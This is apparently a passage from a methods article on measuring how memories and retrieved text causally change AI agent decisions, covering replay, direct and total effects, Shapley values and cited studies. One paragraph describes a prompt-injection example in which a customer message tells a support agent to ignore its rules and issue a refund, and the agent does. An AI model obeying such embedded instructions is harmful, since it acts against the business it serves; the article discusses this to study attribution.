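The original run was serial with the note, so it belongs to one of the first two rows, which together contain 77.5% of runs. The first row can contain at most 30% of runs, the share that would be serial without the note. That leaves at least 47.5% in the second row, where the note was needed, which is 0.475 / 0.775, or 61%, of the serial runs. The second row can contain at most 70% of runs, because the other 30% would be serial without the note. That gives 0.700 / 0.775, or 90%. The probability that this proposal needed the note is therefore between 0.61 and 0.90.

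If the note never discourages the agent from running the tests serially, the third row is zero and the answer is 0.61. This assumption is less safe when the decision is sampled, even if the note recommends serial tests. A small change in the input can alter which command a given random draw produces, so adding the note may switch some runs away from serial tests.

The answer also depends on what "the same run without the note" means. If it means a new run with fresh random draws, the probability is exactly 0.70, because 70% of runs without the note aren't serial. If the original draws are kept, the paired results above suggest 20 of 31, or 0.65, assuming the sampler used for the pairs works like the original one. Both figures fall within the limits.

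The limits apply only if the original proposal came from the same process as the replays, with the same model and a complete record of the input. The experimenter must also have controlled whether the note was present, so two rates taken from ordinary logs wouldn't be enough. The calculation describes serial proposals from this input in general, so it doesn't use anything else the agent wrote in the original run.

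The calculation also treats 77.5% and 30% as exact, although each comes from only 40 runs. An approximate 95% interval for the lower limit is 0.36 to 0.77, and the interval for the upper limit reaches 1. With 400 runs per version and the same percentages, the interval for the lower limit would narrow to about 0.55 to 0.67. The gap between the two limits would remain, because more runs can't show what the original run would have done without the note.

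An average influence of zero can leave it completely unclear whether the memory changed a particular decision. If the agent chose the serial command half of the time in both versions, the limits would be 0 and 1. The note might have made no difference to any run, or it might have reversed the choice in every run, with equal numbers switching each way. By contrast, if the agent never produces an unguessable token without the memory, both limits are 1, and any output containing the token depended on the memory.

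### Choices made before and after the results

These calculations assume that the results didn't influence the choice of what to test or how to score it. An investigator can guard against that influence by preregistering the experiment, which means writing down the comparison, the scoring rule, the number of runs and any margin before collecting results. For the test note, an investigator might register a comparison between the original note and a neutral replacement, with the share of serial commands as the measure.

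Mahale published such a plan for an experiment that hasn't yet taken place, with one primary test and everything else labelled exploratory. When he later noticed that one exploratory measure could give misleading values, he recorded a dated amendment and left the original plan unchanged. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their advance planning was weaker. They fixed the 7.5-point margin beforehand but developed their general framework and criteria after the experiments ended, and their written protocols lack independent timestamps.

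Preregistration doesn't catch faulty scoring. In an early version of Kwon's experiment, the program counted a judge's reply as a failure if it wasn't in the required format. The judge most often broke the format when a stored memory contained two surviving qualifiers, so the program counted some of the clearest successes as failures. The advantage of labelled fields appeared to be 9.3 points. After Kwon fixed the program and repeated the same design, the advantage was 4.0 points. Keeping the raw replies makes such errors easier to find.

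Testing many memories raises the chance of a false positive. If none of 20 notes has any influence and the investigator tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A simple correction is to test each note at the 0.25% level (0.05 / 20).

Comparing the highest and lowest of several conditions also exaggerates differences. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) made this mistake in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*, a study of whether agents treat people differently because of their names. They compared the range of scores across six groups of names with the difference between two repeated runs. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial unequal treatment. But the range of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, even if the groups don't differ. For nine versions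 of a memory, as in the table of replacements for the test note, the ratio would be about 2.6.

Choosing the most striking case has a similar effect. Suppose the investigator tests 20 notes with 40 runs per version, none of the notes has any influence, and the agent chooses the serial command half the time. The largest of the 20 estimated influences will average about 21 percentage points by chance alone. The investigator can use the first round to choose which note to study, but should use new runs to estimate its influence and calculate the limits for a single decision.

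## Effects that arrive later or are shared among several memories

In a long session, a note can affect a decision many steps after the agent reads it. In MemUse, about half of the items the agent acted on had their first visible use after the step in which it read them. By then the agent may have copied the note's advice into a file, and other memories may repeat it, so a test that deletes the note just before the decision can understate its influence.

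Suppose that, in a longer version of the invented session, the note first appears in the input to step 4. Each step is one call to the model. At step 6, the agent writes a file, plan.md, that includes the line "Run the integration tests with one worker." It then works on the rounding error, opens the plan at step 11, and proposes the serial command at step 12. The investigator reruns the session from two places and gets these invented results.

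| Start of the rerun | Change | Serial proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Step 12 | None | 38 of 40 |
| Step 12 | Note deleted from the input | 38 of 40 |
| Step 4 | None | 31 of 40 |
| Step 4 | Note deleted from the input | 12 of 40 |

Deleting the note at step 12 makes no difference because the plan still contains the instruction. But deleting it at step 4 lowers the serial share by 47.5 percentage points, because agents that haven't read the note rarely put the instruction in their plans. The runs from step 4 start with the files as they were at that step, which did not include plan.md.

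### Total and direct effects

The note's total effect includes everything it changed on the way to the decision, including the plan. Its direct effect is what remains when the investigator holds those intermediate changes fixed. If y is a serial proposal, M is the note and F is the content of the plan, then

total effect = P(y | do(M present)) − P(y | do(M absent))

direct effect = P(y | do(M present), do(F = f)) − P(y | do(M absent), do(F = f)).

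The agent writes its own plan in every run used to measure the total effect. The runs used to measure the direct effect all have the same plan, f, whether or not they include the note.

The reruns from step 4 estimate the total effect and support the claim that reading the note raised the probability of a serial proposal by about 47.5 percentage points. The reruns from step 12 estimate the direct effect. They support the claim that removing the note made no detectable difference once the plan specified one worker, but not the claim that the note had no influence.

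The direct effect also depends on what the plan contains. Suppose the investigator removes the line about one worker everywhere it appears in the step-12 input. The agent might then propose the serial command in 26 of 40 runs with the note and 12 of 40 without it. The direct effect would be 35 percentage points instead of zero, because the note is now the only source of the advice. Anyone reporting a direct effect should therefore say what they held fixed and at what value.

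*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) applies the distinction between direct and total effects to experiments that edit an agent's history but leave its files unchanged. Such experiments measure a direct effect. Measuring the total effect requires restarting before the event or changing the history and the files together. Editing only the history can also create an unusual situation, such as a plan that demands one worker when nothing earlier in the session explains why.

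Files can have a large effect on later work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the benchmark reset the project to a correct state each time, but 36.5% when they started from the results of earlier repairs.

### Intervening on a step and running forward

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) provides a general method for estimating total effects. The method keeps the steps before a chosen point as recorded, changes something at that point, and lets the agent continue several times. It then scores each outcome from 0 to 1, compares the distribution of scores with the original result, and reports confidence intervals. The investigator can resample the agent's action, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model. To test a memory, the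 investigator would naturally replace the result of the memory search.

In Shah's example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund is the harmful action, but the agent decided on it one step earlier. Resampling that decision gives the agent a chance to refuse.

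Running forward is complicated because redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. Mahale demonstrates this with an artificial run of four steps. Steps 1 and 3 have no effect on the outcome. Step 2 retrieves a value that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Step 4 is a tool call that repeats this value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the values from steps 2 and 4. In the original run, both values were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows how the average outcome changes when Mahale redraws each step.

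| Redrawn step | Later steps also redrawn | Later steps use their original random draws | Later actions fixed (direct effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no effect on the outcome | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3, no effect on the outcome | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When Mahale redraws the retrieval, it returns 0 half the time. If he lets the tool call change with the retrieval, the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. If he fixes the tool call at 1, the average falls to 0.75. Half of the retrieval's total effect is therefore direct, and the other half passes through the tool call.

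In the first column of results, step 1 appears as important as the retrieval, because rerunning from step 1 also redraws the retrieval. To avoid this problem, Shah takes the cause to be the latest step at which redrawing still has a detectable effect. Mahale applied this rule to 60 artificial runs, and it selected the tool call every time. Choosing the step with the largest effect under the original random draws selected the retrieval in 52 of the 60. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the outcome became settled at the tool call, but the retrieval was the action that made the difference.

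An investigator testing a note can avoid this problem by comparing two groups of new runs from step 4, one with the note and one without it. The agent redraws its later steps in both groups, so variation in those steps doesn't favour either group. Repeating the memory search wouldn't help if the search always returns the same note.

One weakness of Mahale's direct-effect design is that its estimate relies on a combination the agent would rarely produce. When the redrawn retrieval is 0, a tool call of 1 would follow only 10% of the time. He therefore recommends reporting how likely the fixed actions are in the runs where the intervention changed something.

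The percentage of an effect that passed through an intermediate step can also be misleading. The test note might directly encourage serial tests but also lead the agent to give each test its own database, which makes parallel tests safe. In a similar artificial case, Mahale found a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect of +0.40 through a later action, for a total of +0.30. Dividing 0.40 by 0.30 would attribute 133% of the effect to the later action. He recommends leaving the percentage undefined when the direct and total effects have opposite signs.

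Neither method has been tested much on real systems. Shah validated the estimators on artificial runs with known causes and used simulated tools in the demonstrations. Mahale used only artificial runs.

### Delayed effects in longer tasks

A retrieved text can matter mainly because it changes what the agent does next. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle but not her party. The passage was still useful because the agent then searched for her name and found the answer.

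The researchers tested 1,000 questions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. For each passage the agent read, they deleted it from the search results, kept everything before that point, and reran the rest. They combined the changes in the quality of the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns into one score. Separately, they gave the passage to a model with no search history to see whether it improved that model's answer.

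Across 23,322 observations, the two measures of usefulness were almost uncorrelated (−0.026). In 35.7% of the observations, deleting the passage made the search worse on balance, even though the passage hadn't helped the model that read only that passage. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call these passages bridge evidence.

The 35.7% figure doesn't show that the agent needed a third of what it read. Only 3.3% of passages helped the model when read alone, so 35.6% would have fallen in this category even if the two measures were unrelated. The researchers also compared only one altered run with one original run for each passage, so some of the differences may be due to chance. On average, deleting a passage slightly improved the final answer. The finding that a passage's value when read alone poorly predicts its effect in a longer search is better supported than the size of the category.

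The researchers also looked at which names the agent used in its next search. Names that distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones appeared in 6.1% of cases, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. This correlation is consistent with passages helping by supplying search terms, but the agent might have searched for some of those names anyway.

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, varied when an agent could see a memory without changing the memory's text. The agents carried out tasks on simulated websites, with a memory available only at step 1, at every step, or from step 3 onwards. The memories gave either useful advice or plausible but wrong advice. The researchers divide a memory's effect into entry (whether it changes the first action it can affect), propagation (whether the change continues) and recovery (whether the agent returns to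 a correct course).

Wrong advice shown at every step lowered the success rate of all five models, by 20.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and 14.9 for Gemini-3-Flash. A memory about a different task on the same website changed success by at most 3 points. For Qwen3.5-27B, showing the wrong advice at every step did more harm than showing it only at step 1 (p = 0.013), which suggests that repeated exposure added to the damage. Advice shown from step 3 onward had little effect, but a typical run lasted only about seven steps.

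The agents received wrong advice at every step. A language model judged that their first action followed it in 63 to 72% of tasks, but the consequences varied.

| Model | Tasks in which it followed the advice | Success without memory | Success with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 47 | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 42 | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53 | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54 | 46.3% | 27.8% |
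| Qwen3.5-27B | 51 | 49.0% | 23.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models suffer more damage because they lose more ability each time they comply. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a model that succeeds in 23% of tasks can't lose 25 percentage points. The intervals for the first three models also include zero. The researchers chose the 77 tasks because memory had changed the outcome for at least one of the two Qwen models, which probably makes the effects on those models look larger. The Gemini result is more informative because Gemini's results weren't used to select the tasks.

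The same schedule could test whether the integration-test note takes effect immediately. The investigator would show the note only at step 4 in one group, at every step from step 4 onwards in another, and never in a third. If the first two groups chose the serial command equally often, later copies of the note would add little, and its effect would continue through what the agent had already written or done.

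### Rebuilding a memory from altered records

A memory's effect can also begin before the agent reads it, when the memory system selects or summarises past records. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) alter the log of past results, rebuild the memory with the same procedure, and ask the agent the same question. For example, they can swap the scores of two actions or move each action with its score to a different place in the log.

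In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra chose among four ways of sampling data after receiving 24 past results. Swapping the scores produced a corrected change rate of 0.807, while moving the actions and scores together produced a rate of zero. The model's choice therefore depended on which score belonged to which action, not on the order of the results.

The correction accounts for hosted models giving different answers to the same input. The researchers call the model twice in each condition. They calculate how often answers from different conditions disagree, then subtract the average rate of disagreement within conditions. For a choice between two options, the result equals the square of the difference in probability rather than the difference itself, so the test note's 47.5-point influence would give 0.475², or about 0.23.

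The order of records mattered when the memory had limited space. One system kept 16 records and discarded those that had arrived earliest. Restoring the same records in a different order changed which ones the system kept, and the corrected change rate in the agent's decisions was 0.570. The original logs contained the same events, so comparing only the logs would not have revealed the difference in what the agent read.

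Xu, Yang and colleagues also tested whether the effects lasted after the agent gathered new information:

- **Planning experiments:** the agent received eight past results, ran three new experiments and submitted a final choice. Swapping the old scores produced corrected change rates of 0.708 for the first experiment and 0.875 for the final choice. The average result on the final test fell from 0.618 to 0.359.
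- **Fixing code:** the agent chose among 12 possible patches and could apply and test them. Swapping scores in its history changed the first choice in 60.4% of comparisons but the final choice in only 16.7%. The score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875.

In the planning task, three new experiments weren't enough to correct the false history. The agent usually recovered in the coding task, so measuring only its first choice there would have overestimated the effect on the final patch.

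### Several notes with the same advice

Suppose the memory store contains another note, "The integration tests use one database, so run them serially." The agent proposes the serial command with these invented probabilities:

| Notes in the input | Probability of a serial proposal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Either one alone | 0.775 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Removing either note alone lowers the probability by 0.80 − 0.775 = 0.025, although the two notes together raise it by 0.50. An investigator who removes the notes one at a time could therefore conclude that each has almost no effect.

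The Shapley value divides this joint effect among the notes. Each note's share is the amount it adds to the effect, averaged over all the orders in which the notes could enter the input.

| Order | Added by note A | Added by note B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| B, then A | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to the joint effect of 0.50 and divide the credit for it between the notes. They don't predict what would happen if someone deleted a note. Deleting one note would reduce the effect by 0.025, and deleting both would reduce it by 0.50. A value of 0.25 also doesn't mean that the note caused a quarter of the serial proposals.

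The same Shapley values can also arise when the effect requires both notes. Suppose one note reads "The checkout tests share a database" and the other reads "Run tests one at a time if they share a database." If the probability of running the tests serially is 0.80 with both notes and 0.30 with one or neither, each note raises that probability by 0 when added first and by 0.50 when added second. Both again have a Shapley value of 0.25, but deleting either one now removes the whole effect. Reporting the probability for every combination of notes distinguishes this case from the previous one.

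Memories often depend on one another. On LongMemEval, Behnam and Wang found that the model answered about 20% of questions correctly when at least one required memory was missing from its input, and 73% when all were present. Testing a necessary memory while others are missing could therefore make it look worthless.

Shah uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the steps in a run. In an artificial example, a failure occurred only if two steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third step almost nothing. All the values added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. Redrawing one step at a time gave effects that added up to more than this total.

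Shapley values also depend on which memories the investigator includes. If adding a third copy of the advice left the serial probability at 0.80, each note's value would fall from 0.25 to about 0.17, even though the original two notes had not changed.

### Memories that the retriever never shows

Researchers can't estimate a memory's value from logs if a fixed retrieval rule always leaves that memory out. An analysis of those logs may still report a value near zero, which looks the same as evidence that the memory is useless.

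Behnam and Wang address this by replacing some of the retrieved memories with randomly chosen ones. Their Causal Memory Policy reserves some places in the model's input for memories drawn at random, with known probabilities, from a chosen pool, and the retriever fills the other places as usual. Because the draw is random, a question's difficulty can't determine which pool memories fill the reserved places.

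The method divides the random places evenly among the memories. With 90 questions and two random places per question, there are 180 places for 32 memories, so each memory appears in a random place five or six times. If the system instead included each memory independently with the same average frequency, about a third would appear fewer than five times. The estimated value of a memory is the average score when it appeared minus the average score when it didn't.

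Behnam and Wang measured how often this estimate ranked a memory needed for the test questions above one that wasn't needed. On LongMemEval, their method did so 66% of the time, compared with 54% for randomly adding or removing memories from the store (chance is 50%). The two methods performed almost equally for memories the retriever nearly always selected, so the improvement came from showing the model memories it would otherwise not have seen.

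Five or six appearances are too few for a reliable claim about one memory. For a decision that occurs half of the time, the standard error would be about

√(0.25 / 5.6 + 0.25 / 84.4) = 0.22,

which gives a 95% interval of about ±43 percentage points. Estimates this imprecise can be useful for ranking many memories but wouldn't establish that the test note influenced the agent.

Averaging over many questions also hides a memory's value for the few questions to which it applies. On LoCoMo, most of the required memories mattered for only one question in 30. When Behnam and Wang estimated values separately for each question, the ranking was correct 78% of the time, compared with 58% when they averaged across questions. But a developer can't tell from an estimate for one question which memories to keep for later questions, and no average Behnam and Wang tried had a correlation above 0.10 with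 a memory's later contribution.

Choosing the pool is another unsolved problem. The researchers deliberately included the memories relevant to the test questions. They also tried three rules that a deployed system could use to choose the pool, but the rules selected almost none of the required memories.

Srivastava uses a more direct test, called Causal Memory Intervention. For each candidate memory, the model answers without it, with it and with an altered version of it. The method keeps the memory if it improves the score and the altered version doesn't score higher. On 87 questions, useful memories raised the score by an average of 0.307. Irrelevant memories lowered it by 0.009 and harmful ones by 0.033.

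This shows that useful memories can have a measurable effect, but the procedure needs the correct answer to score the model. It also used labels that identified harmful memories, so its success at rejecting them doesn't come only from the intervention. Srivastava describes the altered version as a test of stability, but a memory whose benefit disappeared after a small change would still pass.

Because Causal Memory Intervention tests each memory alone, it would assign 0.475 to each of the two duplicate notes in the invented example. These values add up to 0.95, almost twice the notes' joint effect. If the agent instead needed both notes together, the method would assign zero to each. It also considers only memories that its retriever proposes, whereas random exposure can test memories the retriever misses, if they are in the pool.

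*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) defines the credit for a memory operation, such as storing a note, as the reward for a run minus the reward for the same run without that operation. Measuring this directly takes one replay per operation. To reduce the number of replays, the method also uses records of which memories the system retrieved and which ones the model cited in correct answers. It assigns zero credit when the system never retrieved the memory. Zero is a reasonable estimate of the operation's effect in that run, but not of the effect that reading the memory would have had. The model may also cite memories that had no effect on its answer.

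### The cost of rerunning long sessions

Measuring the total effect takes more computation because the agent has to repeat everything after the note arrived. In the invented session, 40 runs of each version from step 12 take 80 model calls. Starting from step 4 takes about 720 calls, because each run has nine steps. Testing every combination of ten notes would take 1,024 versions and about 369,000 calls. Shah reduces the number of calls by sampling random orders, but the estimates are less precise.

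Runs also diverge. An agent without the note may propose the test command at step 9 or step 15, so comparing the runs at step 12 would mix different decisions. The investigator should instead compare the first test command in each run and limit how long a run can continue.

A restored environment may also differ from the original in ways that aren't obvious. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment, whose tools failed at random, at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. Five restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that as well, all the runs matched.

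Comparing the restored copies only with each other would not have revealed this error, and neither would comparing the final scores, which were the same in every case. An investigator therefore needs to compare an unchanged restored run with the original session, step by step.

Some actions can't be repeated safely, such as sending an email or making a payment. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step in a failed run and checks whether the replacement leads to success. It reruns the later steps where it can and otherwise uses a language model to predict the outcome. The paper reports 555 successful repairs out of 1,299 failures, but the altered runs were executed for only one of the four sets of tasks. The other three sets account for 354 of the repairs (64%), all based on predicted outcomes. A prediction may help a developer find a possible cause, but it doesn't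 measure what the agent would have done.

If the original session can't be restored, a developer can test the note in future sessions by randomly including or withholding it before the agent starts work. This measures the note's average effect in those sessions, not its effect on the original decision. As in a replay, each session needs its own copy of the files and the memory store.
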